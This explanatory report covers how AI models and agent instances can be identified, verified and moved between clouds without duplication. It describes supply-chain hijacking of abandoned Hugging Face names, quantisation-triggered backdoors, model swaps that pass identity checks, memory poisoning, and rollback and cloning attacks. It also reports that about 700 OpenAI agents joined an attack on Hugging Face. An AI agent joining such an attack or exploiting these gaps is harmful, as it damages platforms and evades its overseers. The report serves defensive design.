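Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. Google had marked its listings as verified. The researchers registered abandoned author names and uploaded models under them, with code that connected back to the researchers' servers. Once the platforms deployed these models, the researchers had access to the environments that ran them.

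They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Some of these projects still worked normally, because Hugging Face redirects requests when a model moves to a new owner. That redirect stops working if someone else registers the old owner's name, and the project then downloads the impostor's model.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared. Unit 42 advises developers to request a specific Git commit as well as a name. This helps because an impostor can take over the name but not the commit hash.

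### Identical models and descendants

Digests can show that two models are identical, but not that one descends from the other. Yet descent often matters more. If researchers find a backdoor in V0, the clinic needs to know that V1 may have inherited it.

The simplest evidence of descent is a signed declaration. V1's manifest can include V0's digest, and the quantised version V2's manifest can include V1's, so that anyone can follow the links back to the developer's original. If the clinic had fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that only works together with its base model, V1's manifest would need to cover the files of both. These declarations are easy to make and precise, but a publisher can name the wrong parent by mistake or deliberately omit one it doesn't want to disclose.

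For a quantised model, an outsider can test the declaration by repeating the conversion and comparing the result. To see how often this is possible, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running quantised models on personal computers. None contained enough information to repeat the conversion exactly. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available, but there was no record of how the publisher had built the conversion software.

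They then tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories. They matched one file using only the information on the model cards. After supplying two missing details, they matched seven on an x86 processor, the common type in PCs and servers. One detail was the publisher's choice of precision for each tensor, which is recorded in the file but not on the card. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. They matched only five on an ARM processor. The file they couldn't match on either processor came from an older release of the software.

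Some conversions also use calibration statistics, which the publisher gathers by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics for one model from the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to supply its own calibration file. A manifest for V2 that outsiders could check would need the digests of V1 and this file, the precision of each tensor, the software release and its build settings.

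Suppose Provider B quantises the clinic's weights as it loads them, and identifies the result by V1's digest plus the words "4 bits". Many slightly different sets of weights would fit that description, so it would be safer for Provider B to save the quantised weights and hash those.

A match shows only that the publisher converted the weights honestly. Liu and Tsai cite earlier research on models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once quantised. Repeating the conversion of such a model would reproduce the harmful version exactly.

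### Fingerprints taken from the weights

When a publisher doesn't declare a model's parent, investigators who can download the model can compare its weights with those of likely parents. Fine-tuning tends to change each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Two models that start training from different random values don't have similar weights, even if they have the same design. A *weight fingerprint* is a summary of the weights that, unlike a digest, preserves these similarities.

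Cisco tested this idea with VAIL, where Leshin and Shah work on behavioural fingerprints. NVIDIA has disclosed that it built some of its Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family, and others on its own weights or Meta's Llama, so the researchers had known relationships to look for. Cisco compared the weights of 184 models, of which 12.0% belonged to the Qwen family. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the closest matches to the Qwen-based Nemotron models, 1.74 times their share of the collection. VAIL compared the behaviour of 1,159 models and found a similar pattern, with Qwen models making up 28.1% of the closest matches and 14.9% of the collection. Qwen models were not consistently overrepresented among the closest matches to Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented descent from Qwen weights.

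These figures support the general idea, but they are averages over groups of models and don't give an error rate for a single one. In Cisco's comparison, almost four-fifths of the closest matches to the Qwen-based models were not Qwen models, although some of those may also have been related. An investigator could use such a match to decide which models to examine first, but it would be weak evidence that one model came from another.

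Fingerprints can mislead in several ways. Cisco warns that models can behave alike because they share training data or learned from the same teacher model, and it requires evidence that one set of weights came from the other before formally claiming provenance. Similarity also doesn't show which model came first. If another clinic fine-tuned V0, its model might resemble V1 even though neither descends from the other. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder the units within a layer and adjust the next layer to match. The model still gives the same answers, but comparing weights position by position would show little resemblance.

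*AI Identification* proposes a different use for similarity: deciding whether a changed model keeps its registered identity. The model would keep it if its files had changed by less than a threshold chosen by regulators. The paper reports no tests of the measure and acknowledges that a new file format or quantisation could distort it. The larger problem is that a model can be very similar to the registered version without being safe to treat as that version. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that need only a few well-chosen changes to the weights. The similarity score would be more useful as evidence that two versions are linked than as a test of whether they should share an identity.

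### Publishing a digest for a closed model

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still publish a digest of them, because nobody can recover the weights from it. Outsiders can then check who signed the digest and whether two announcements refer to the same version. In the GPT-4o episode, a published digest would have identified the version that OpenAI said it was restoring, but users would still have had to trust that OpenAI was running it.

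People with access to the weights can check more. An auditor who tests a closed model at the developer's offices can hash the files and put the digest in the audit report. If a court later orders the developer to hand over the version involved in an incident, the developer can't substitute another, because its files wouldn't match the published digest. A cloud company hosting the model can make the same comparison when it receives the files.

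*AI Identification* also proposes that the developer use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that it has weights matching the registered digest. However, the proposal contradicts itself because it rejects recomputing the digest inside the proof as too slow for large models, but includes that calculation among the things the proof verifies. The paper puts the practical limit of current tools at roughly 10 to 50 million parameters, while the clinic's model has 70 billion. Even a working proof would only show that the developer has the weights. A relying party would need something else, such as hardware attestation, to know that the host is using them to answer requests.

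## Issuing identifiers that no single cloud provider controls

A digest can identify the clinic's weights and configuration, but someone still has to assign an identifier to the agent that runs on them. Provider A could do this, since it already gives an identity to every program on its machines, and the clinic could show that identity to the laboratory.

Provider A's credential describes a program in the clinic's account at Provider A, so it stops working when the clinic moves its agent to Provider B. Provider A then has no reason to vouch for the agent, and Provider B gives it a new name with no connection to the old one. The laboratory would see one agent disappear and an unfamiliar one appear.

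Cloud companies can *federate* their identity services, meaning one accepts the other's credentials. A program at Provider A can then read a file stored at Provider B. But federation doesn't help a program that moves to Provider B, because its old credential still describes something running at Provider A.

An identifier that survives the move therefore needs an issuer independent of both hosts. The laboratory also needs a way to find the issuer's public key and to learn when an identifier is no longer valid. The issuer can still use the hosts' own identity services to check that it is giving the credential to the right program.

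### Workload identity

In cloud engineering, a *workload* is a running program, or a group of programs, that does one job. SPIFFE, a standard for short-lived credentials, gives each workload a name such as `spiffe://clinic.example/booking-agent`. The "clinic.example" part is the *trust domain*, a set of workloads that share one issuing authority. When the agent starts, a small program on the same machine checks it, and the authority signs a certificate that ties the name to a key.

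The clinic can issue the same name at both providers if it runs the authority itself, but if Provider A runs it, the name is no more portable than any other cloud identity. The laboratory also needs the public keys of the clinic's trust domain, and the two organisations have to arrange that exchange themselves.

Many companies already use SPIFFE. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing related standards in a working group called WIMSE. The group's document list, IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, showed seven active drafts in June 2026, including an architecture, an identifier and a credential format. According to the IETF's notes from the group's July meeting, federation between identity systems is outside its current work, but the group may need to discuss it because enough people are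 interested.

Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* includes the abstract of the architecture draft, which defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose, "potentially comprising one or more running instances". One workload identifier could therefore cover a thousand copies of the clinic's chat assistant.

Some engineers want to apply these standards directly to AI agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) combines WIMSE with OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a user's account at another service. According to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, by the security vendor SecureW2, the draft requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE name. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also proposed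 independent identities for agents, in a version that expired on 1 September. Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and anyone can submit one to the IETF, so a draft is weak evidence that the IETF supports the idea.

### Domain names

The clinic can keep the domain clinic.example whichever company hosts its software, so domain names are an obvious basis for a portable identifier. The open specification behind Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives agents names such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. In the project's example, another agent can check that the name belongs to a domain, that its registration is current and that the agent using it holds the right key. A transparency log, which is an append-only public record, helps make the registration checkable.

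The Linux Foundation announced the Agent Name Service (ANS) in June 2026. Developers can already run a reference implementation, but in November the project still described its published specifications as drafts. Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* reports that ANS can detect changes to an agent's code and operational history, but a check on code might not cover the clinic's weights, which are data that the code loads. The version number in the name doesn't reliably show a change in the model either, because a publisher can leave it at 1.0.0 after changing the model.

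Another proposal, DNSid, focuses on ownership. Innovation Labs (2026) submitted it to the IETF as a draft in June. It would use the domain name system to link each agent to a record of the organisation responsible for it, and the record would remain usable as the agent's platform and credentials changed. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, a large domain-name company that would presumably gain if agents needed such records.

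Both schemes depend on the clinic keeping its domain. If the clinic forgets to renew clinic.example, someone else can register the domain, much as Unit 42's researchers took over abandoned author names on Hugging Face.

### Decentralised and legal entity identifiers

A *decentralised identifier* (DID) is a string that leads to a short document listing the public keys of whoever controls it. The World Wide Web Consortium made DIDs a standard in 2022, and the social network Bluesky uses them for its accounts. The creator of a DID chooses one of many "methods", which determines where the document is kept, such as on an ordinary website or in a shared registry. Under most methods, the clinic could replace a key without changing the identifier, which is useful when the clinic moves to a new host.

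Both the clinic and an impostor can create a decentralized identifier (DID) without permission. The laboratory would therefore need a credential from someone it trusts to know that a particular DID belongs to the clinic.

A *legal entity identifier* (LEI) is a 20-character code for an organisation. Banks and financial regulators use LEIs to track who is party to a transaction. Issuers supervised by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) check each applicant against official records. A newer "verifiable" form adds signed credentials that let a company prove an LEI is its own. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, September 2026) reports on GLEIF's proposal to use this form for agents that make payments.

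As of late 2026, organisations use SPIFFE, DIDs and LEIs, though mostly for things other than AI agents. WIMSE's main documents, ANS and DNSid are still drafts.

| Scheme | Who issues the identifier | What the scheme ties together | What survives a change of host | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | The authority for a trust domain, which the operator or the host may run | A workload's name and a key | The name, if the operator runs the authority | Stop renewing the short-lived credential |
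| ANS | A registration authority | An agent's name, a domain and a key | The name, while the operator keeps the domain | End the registration, whose status others can check |
| DNSid | Presumably the holder of the domain | An agent and the organisation responsible for it | The identifier and the ownership record | Presumably, change the record |
| DID | Whoever creates it | An identifier and its controller's keys | The identifier, under most methods | Replace the keys or deactivate the document, if the method allows it |
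| LEI | An issuer that GLEIF accredits | A code and a legal organisation, plus keys in the verifiable form | The whole identifier, because it refers to the operator | The issuer revokes the verifiable credential |

An operator can combine several of these. ANS supports both DIDs and LEIs, according to Biometric Update.

### A swapped model with valid papers

The schemes in the table mostly identify an agent's owner or address, and weights do not appear in the third column. A host can therefore change the model without changing the agent's identity.

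Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority for agents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, using five language models as the agents, and added one layer of defence at a time. With no defences, attacks by an outsider without credentials failed 20% of the time, when the model refused the request. Requiring an identity stopped this attack every time. Attacks using forged or stolen certificates failed 56% of the time with the identity check alone, and every time once the system also checked who had issued the certificate.

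The identity checks stopped none of the model swaps, because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. After Nguyen and Husain added a check that compared the running model with the approved one, the system stopped all of them. An altered system prompt also passed the identity checks, though some models refused to follow it.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the gap exists than that the remedy works. The comparison ran in the same program as everything else, and nobody tried to misrepresent which model was running, as Provider A could.

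### Three kinds of deception

Chan and colleagues derive three threats from the first three of their conditions for trusting an ID.

*Tampering* means altering an ID on its way to the relying party. Someone on the network might change the agent's ID before it reaches the laboratory, to hide a past malfunction. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, prevents this in transit. A signature would also expose changes made later, when the ID is stored in a database or passes through another company.

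*ID spoofing* means making up an ID and claiming that someone else wrote it. For example, an impostor could write an ID that names the clinic as its author. A digital signature defends against this if the laboratory can find out whose key made the signature. All the schemes in the table offer some help in identifying the key's owner, through a certificate, a registration, a DID document or an ownership record.

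*Instance spoofing* means attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. A signature on the ID doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can copy the signature too. Chan and colleagues suggest tying the ID to each output, as C2PA ties a provenance claim to a photo. In a long interaction, each signed record could also include a cryptographic link to the previous one.

For the booking agent, the simplest version is probably a credential that contains the agent's public key. The agent signs every request with the matching private key. Each request should include the intended recipient, the time and a fresh random number from the laboratory, so that nobody can record it and send it again. These signatures protect well against outsiders but much less well against the host, which can read the private key from the agent's memory unless special hardware protects it.

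### The owner or the instance

Developers of these schemes disagree about what an agent's identity should establish. Innovation Labs says that what is missing is a durable way to find the organisation accountable for the agent. This is appealing because a laboratory that receives a request from a clinic's agent can't sue the agent or take a complaint to it. If the clinic is liable for whatever its agents do, the laboratory may only need to know that the request came from the clinic.

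On the other side, Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that every working agent must have its own unique identifier. But it asks for uniqueness only within the agent's operating environment. That wouldn't be enough for the clinic, because two clouds could use the same identifier for different agents.

The July attack on the model repository Hugging Face shows why the owner's name can be too coarse to identify an agent. METR, an AI research organisation, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had worked together and 700 of them had joined the attack, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*. An identifier for OpenAI would have been the same for all 1,200, so it would have shown whom to contact but not which 700 agents to stop.

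The same issue came up in a joint session of the WIMSE and OAuth groups at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the discussion showed engineers have not always separated the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. She gives the example of an agent that creates a second agent to do part of its task, and asks what a service needs to know about the second one. A service may need proof of permission without needing to know which person gave it. She worries that shared identifiers could let companies connect a person's activities across services.

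NIST has not settled the matter either. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. That conference listing refers to a planned demonstration project, but in November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still called the project "potential". The November document uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". By then, NCCoE had released a summary of the responses and was accepting further comments on a rolling basis.

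Identifying both the owner and the instance seems better than identifying only one. If the laboratory knows only the owner, it may have to block every agent the clinic runs to stop one. If it knows only the instance, it has nobody to hold responsible, and the operator can replace a discredited identifier with a new one. An instance identifier signed by the accountable organisation avoids both problems.

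### National schemes in China and Estonia

China has begun to issue codes to individual agents. In June 2026, its market regulator released a national standard for connecting agents (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, *South China Morning Post*). The standard has seven parts, including ones on identity codes, identity management and finding agents on other systems. In July, officials issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, according to *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026).

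China's series of agent interconnection standards is numbered GB/Z 185-2026, according to 新浪网's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The prefix "GB/Z" marks guidance rather than a mandatory standard. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reports that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers but doesn't yet prescribe how to authenticate the agents. If an identity code refers to an agent as a product, all running copies of that agent would presumably share it.

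Estonia started with a similar ambition and has since reduced it. In June, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced an "AI personal identification code" with limits on what an agent could do. For example, an agent might be able to view data but not make payments, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). By October, the government had narrowed its draft to a code that shows when an agent is acting for a person. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), only individuals could register at first, with one agent each, so the clinic, as a company, couldn't register its booking agent.

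Cybernetica, which helped build Estonia's digital government, submitted 11 pages of objections to a bill on registering AI agents. It argued that registration isn't enough and that agents need authentication and signing as strong as the country's ID cards provide, according to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*. This seems right, since a code in a register identifies an agent but doesn't prove that whoever presents the code is that agent.

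*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November. Parliament still has to vote on it. Estonia's approach is firmly on the owner's side of the dispute, since the person remains responsible for whatever the agent does.

### An identifier for the booking agent

The clinic can issue N1's identifier itself. It generates a random string of 128 bits, which takes 32 characters to write out. It doesn't need a central registry to avoid duplicates, because there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible strings. If people around the world created a trillion identifiers in this way, the chance that any two would match is roughly

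(10^12)² / (2 × 2^128) ≈ 1.5 × 10^-15

or about 1.5 in a million billion. The estimate assumes that the random numbers are good. Virtual machines that start from the same saved state can sometimes produce the same "random" string, so the clinic should generate the identifier on a machine that it controls.

Nguyen and Husain instead use the SHA-256 hash of the agent's public key as the identifier. This ties the identifier to the key, but replacing the key would change the identifier, and they did not study key replacement. Similarly, if the identifier were the digest of V1's manifest, it would change in week four, when Provider B quantises the weights. A random string avoids this problem because it isn't derived from anything that might change.

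The clinic makes the connections in a credential that it signs and can replace.

| Part of the credential | Value in week one | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | N1's random string | Never |
| Operator | The clinic's name and signature | The signature changes with every credential |
| Weights | Digest of V1's manifest | When the weights change |
| Configuration | Digest of C1's manifest | When the prompt, tools or software change |
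| Host and deployment | Provider A, D1 | When the deployment changes |
| Agent's public key | A key made for use at Provider A | At each change of host, or more often |
| Expiry | One hour after issue | With every credential |

When the agent sends a request, the laboratory finds the clinic's public key through clinic.example and uses it to check the credential's signature. It then uses the agent's public key from the credential to check the request's signature. If both signatures are valid, the laboratory knows that the clinic authorised this key to act as N1 and approved V1 for it, but it doesn't yet know whether Provider A is running V1.

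### Who should hold the key

The clinic should hold the key that signs these credentials, because it is responsible for the agent and decides whether to change the model or the host.

If Provider A held this key, it could sign a credential for a cheaper model, or for a second copy of N1 that the clinic didn't know about. After the clinic left, Provider A could keep signing as the clinic, or refuse to sign the credential that N1 needed at Provider B. One cloud company would then control the identifier, even if its format were portable.

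The host still needs access to the agent's own private key, because the agent has to sign its requests. A dishonest host could misuse that key, but only until the credential expires. With one-hour credentials, Provider A could act as N1 for at most an hour after the clinic's last renewal. However, N1 would need 672 credentials over four weeks, and would stop working if the clinic's signing service were down for more than an hour.

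The clinic should keep its main key offline and use it only to authorise a second key, which signs the hourly credentials. The second key can sit in a hardware security module, a device that signs documents without revealing the key. A small clinic that doesn't want to run this itself could reasonably pay another company to do it, but not a host such as Provider A. It would also be unwise to let Provider A manage clinic.example, since whoever controls the domain's records could direct the laboratory to a different public key.

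### Revoking an identifier

A service that dislikes an agent's behaviour can already cancel its access token, but as Chan and colleagues point out, this doesn't stop the agent from going to other services. Revoking N1's credential would affect every service that checks it. How much the clinic should revoke depends on what went wrong:

- If N1 malfunctions, the clinic stops renewing its credential. It can also publish a list of revoked credentials, which the laboratory should check before doing anything serious, such as cancelling a blood test.
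- If someone breaks into Provider A, the clinic revokes the credentials for D1 and issues new ones elsewhere. N1 keeps its identifier.
- If V1 turns out to have a backdoor, the clinic withdraws its approval of that manifest, and every agent that runs on V1 loses its credential.
- If a thief steals the second key, the clinic uses its main key to replace it and announces the date from which nobody should trust the old one.

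Chan and colleagues recommend that everyone who can see an ID be able to learn if an attacker has compromised it. Otherwise an innocent operator may get the blame for what the attacker's agent did. They also advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

If the clinic is at fault, it has little reason to revoke its own credentials. The laboratory can refuse the clinic's requests, and an LEI issuer can revoke the credential that ties the clinic to its legal identity, but neither can stop the clinic from signing new credentials for other agents. To take an operator's agents out of service, a regulator would need its own public list, and services would have to agree to check it.

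Even after revocation, the clinic should keep the record of what N1 referred to and never give the identifier to another agent. A patient may not discover a missing appointment until months after the clinic has retired the agent that cancelled it.

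## Moving an instance between clouds without losing or duplicating its identity

In week three, the clinic moves its booking agent, N1, from Provider A to Provider B. It has to move N1's history as well as its weights and prompt, because a fresh agent with the same identifier would have no record of N1's commitments to the laboratory. Copying the history is easy, but it leaves the original in place, so the clinic also has to make sure that only one agent acts as N1 afterwards, which is harder.

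### The handover in seven steps

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* describes a protocol in which the operator stops the old copy before saving its state and lets the new copy act only after checking it. The steps below adapt that protocol to the clinic, but who signs what is an inference.

1. The clinic signs an order to pause N1. The agent takes no new tasks and finishes or cancels those under way.
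2. The agent saves its conversations, memory, pending tasks and configuration, hashes each file, and signs the list of digests with its private key. Provider A then shuts the agent down and signs a statement confirming this.
3. The clinic signs a handover statement. It names N1, the old and new deployments, the digest of the list, and a *handover number*, which rises from 1 to 2.
4. Provider B loads the weights and the saved state, compares their digests with the clinic's records, and signs a statement of what it loaded. The clinic checks Provider B, ideally through hardware attestation.
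5. The clinic signs and publishes a revocation of N1's credential at Provider A. It also cancels any passwords and access tokens that N1 used there, such as its token for the calendar.
6. The clinic signs a one-hour credential for N1 at Provider B, with the same identifier, a new public key and handover number 2.
7. The clinic records the revocation and the new credential, attaches both hosts' statements, and signs the entry.

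| Part of N1's record | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | N1's random string | Same |
| Weights | V1 | V1 |
| Configuration | C2 | C3 |
| Deployment and host | D2, Provider A | D3, Provider B |
| Agent's public key | Key made at Provider A | Key made at Provider B |
| Handover number | 1 | 2 |
| State at handover | None | Digest of the list from step 2 |

The clinic could avoid an interruption by issuing the new credential before revoking the old one, but two copies could then act as N1. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) deliberately leaves a gap in which no copy has permission to act. If something crashes during the gap, the agent stops, which is better than having two copies act at once. If Provider B fails after step 5, the clinic can choose a third host and raise the number to 3, so that a late start at Provider B has no effect.

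In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) remove the gap between retiring the old copy and activating the new one by doing both in a single transaction. Their guarantee holds only if every action passes through software that checks the same ledger. The laboratory and the clinic's other contacts are unlikely to share a ledger.

The gap can be short if the clinic sends the weights to Provider B in advance, since a download of that size took 37 minutes in Kliukovkin's test. The agent's memory is probably tiny by comparison. But if the laboratory doesn't check for revoked credentials, the clinic should wait for the old credential to expire, which could take an hour.

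The digest from step 2 shows that Provider B received the files that left Provider A, but it can't rule out that Provider A altered N1's memory before the agent hashed it. The clinic can reduce this risk by having N1 submit a digest of its state, along with the previous digest, whenever it renews its credential. Provider A would then have trouble rewriting last week's memory during the move, though it could still alter new memories as N1 formed them.

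### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have published a test of such a handover between competing cloud companies. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists as an open question whether an agent created on the Agentverse platform can prove its identity on Amazon's cloud.

The closest work is probably the trials in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*. In one, an agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, and then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. It kept its identity record, existing memory and 22 old task numbers, while an authority number rose from 8 to 14 over the handovers and restarts. In another, agents moved from Codex to an environment hosted by another AI service, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, although a person supervised them and the tasks were simple arithmetic.

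After each move, the software blocked the old copies from running by checking a record on the old machine. The machines shared no lock, and a malicious host could ignore the record and run an old copy. The paper explicitly excludes such copies from its guarantee.

*Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) tested whether memory is still useful after a change of model. Its format hashes every memory, including pending actions, and signs the whole collection. In a pilot with 50 tasks and three pairs of older models, agents that received the memory averaged 84% to 88% of the original agents' performance, compared with 35% without it. The format has no rule against two copies using the same memory. The software that loads the memory also summarises or drops less relevant entries to save space, so N1 could lose a promise to the laboratory even if every hash matched. The clinic should exempt pending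 actions from being summarised or dropped.

Cloud companies have more mature tools for moving *confidential virtual machines*, which are simulated computers that run inside a trusted execution environment. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes how Intel's version works. A small protected service on each physical machine checks the other machine against a policy, and the two services exchange encryption keys. The old machine sends most of the memory while the virtual machine is still running, then pauses it and sends the rest of what the new machine needs to start it. Intel's design allows only one copy to run at a time.

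This is close to what the clinic needs, but cloud companies use it mainly to maintain their own machines. The host's software carries out the move, so Provider A and Provider B would have to cooperate and use compatible hardware. The review, by Google and Intel, also found a flaw that let a host take over a protected machine completely, and four that leaked memory from Intel's own protected software. Intel has fixed all five. The review didn't cover the service that checks the two machines, because that service wasn't ready. AMD has a similar system, but its specification doesn't cover how the state travels between machines, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024).

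### Provider A keeps running its copy

Suppose Provider A signs the statement in step 2 but leaves N1 running. If that copy contacts the laboratory, its request carries handover number 1. The laboratory has already seen number 2, so it should refuse the request and tell the clinic.

An honest host can cause the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that pauses when its machine runs short of memory and resumes after another program has taken over its work. The first program had a *lease*, which is exclusive permission to act for a limited time. Once the lease expires, the operator can give the work to another program, but the first may not have stopped, so the service that receives the requests has to check the number too.

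N1's one-hour credential works as a lease if the clinic never lets two such credentials be valid at the same time. Neither the lease nor the number can undo a request that N1 has already sent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes this point about leases. A service that has never dealt with N1 has no earlier number for comparison, so it would need to look up the current number in the clinic's published record.

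### Two copies from one saved state

After a crash, Provider B might restore the same saved state twice. Both copies would have the same key and handover number, so no one could use these to tell them apart.

The clinic can detect the duplication when the copies renew their credentials. He and Yu's design accepts at most one successor to each state, so if both copies report a successor to the same state, the clinic accepts the first and refuses the second. Until then, both copies could act at the same time for up to an hour. If N1 numbers its requests, the laboratory might notice sooner, because it could receive two different requests numbered 512.

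He and Yu checked their rules in a computer model with 2.8 million possible states and found no violations, but they haven't tested the rules on a real database.

Many cloud machines already have a simpler safeguard against accidental copies. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes the VM Generation ID, a number that changes when someone clones a virtual machine or restores it from a saved state, but not when the machine reboots or moves while running. N1's software could watch this number and request a new key whenever it changed. But the host's software supplies the number, so a dishonest operator could leave it unchanged.

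Trusted execution environments don't automatically prevent copying. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications designed for SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs. An attacker who controlled the machine could exploit 14 of them by running several copies at once. Three of the 14 used a counter that only goes up, which protected them against the restoration of old data. They were still vulnerable to copying because the counter can show that a copy has the latest state, but not that it is the only copy.

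SGX normally encrypts saved data so that only the same machine can read it. This prevents an attacker from starting a copy elsewhere, but it also prevents the clinic from moving N1. The researchers' tool, CloneBuster, detects copies from the way they compete for a processor's fast memory, so it works only within one machine. The researchers conclude that a complete defence needs a trusted third party. The clinic's signing service can be that third party for N1 as long as it keeps a single record of the current credential's holder, even if it runs on several servers.

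### An old state in place of the current one

If Provider B restores N1's Monday state on Wednesday, N1 will have no record of the blood test it booked on Tuesday and will book another. At N1's next renewal, the clinic would see that its latest digest was from Monday. The laboratory might also notice that N1 was reusing request numbers.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this kind of failure with a simulated bank. An agent made a payment, and the researchers then restored the agent to a point before the payment. It paid again in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The bank recognised repeated payments by their reference numbers, but the restored agent had created a new number each time.

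They also tested whether restored agents could reuse a manager's single-use approval. Reuse worked in both attempts when the service checked only the approval's signature, but failed every time when the service kept a list of used approvals. The laboratory should keep such a list too. The researchers propose software that would compare an agent's new requests with its past ones, but they haven't built it.

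Sometimes the clinic will want to restore an old state, for example after an attacker plants false instructions in N1's memory. In He and Yu's design, the restored state becomes the newest entry in the agent's history and doesn't revive old permissions. Zhu and Wang likewise assign a new sequence number and don't give back any allowance the agent has already used. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues built a system for confidential cloud software that permits authorised restores, blocks others, and logs what happens (*It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, 2025). For N1, the clinic should keep the identifier, raise the handover number, and give the restored agent a list of everything it has done since that state was saved.

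### Automatic scaling

Cloud platforms often start extra copies of a program when demand rises. This is harmless for the clinic's chat assistant because each patient's chat is still a separate instance, whether deployment D3 runs on three machines or twelve. Provider B can number the copies D3/1 to D3/12, give each its own key, and never reuse a number. If all the garbled answers came from D3/7, an investigator would know which machine to examine. But the numbers don't prove how many copies exist, because Provider B assigns them.

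The same feature could start five copies of N1. Five programs requesting N1's credential from the clinic at once would be a warning sign, and the clinic should issue only one credential.

If the clinic wants several agents to share the work, each needs its own instance identifier, linked to N1's. Giving each agent all of N1's permissions could raise the total limit. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent may spend 100 units, and two successors that each inherit that permission can spend 200 between them. In their prototype, successors divide the original allowance. If N1 may make 100 bookings a day, the clinic could allow one successor 60 and the other 40.

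### Emergency failover

Suppose instead that Provider A loses its network connection at 9:40, before the planned move. The clinic can't reach N1 to stop it. N1's credential expires at 10:30, and the clinic's last copy of N1's state is from 9:30.

The safest choice is to wait until 10:30, plus a minute or so in case the clocks differ, and then start N1 at Provider B. If patients can't wait, the clinic could start N1 there immediately with handover number 2, but limit it to answering questions until the old credential expires. If Provider A reconnects at 10:00, its copy might still change a booking, but Provider B's copy couldn't. Requests with number 1 that arrive after number 2 has come into use would show that the copies had overlapped.

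N1 would also have lost ten minutes of its history. Before it changes anything, the clinic should ask the laboratory for every request it received from N1 after 9:30. If the laboratory can't say whether a request took effect, a person should decide whether to repeat it.

### Why a host cannot prove deletion

Signatures can expose two copies if both contact outsiders. If the laboratory and a pharmacy each receive a request numbered 512 from N1, and the requests differ, the two signatures are strong evidence that something has duplicated N1 or misused its key. However, someone has to compare the requests, and this check can't detect a copy that Provider A runs privately, because that copy sends no requests to outsiders.

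Provider A also cannot prove that it has deleted N1. It could copy the files to another disk, erase the originals, and still send any evidence it could have sent after a real deletion, so the clinic could not tell whether a copy remained. If the clinic knew exactly how much storage Provider A had, it could ask Provider A to fill all of it with random data and read the data back, leaving no room for N1, but nobody outside a large cloud company knows exactly how much storage the company has.

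If the clinic had encrypted N1's memory from the start, so that it was readable only inside a trusted execution environment, destroying the key would make any leftover copies useless. The clinic would still have to trust that the hardware had never leaked the key and that no other copy of the key existed.

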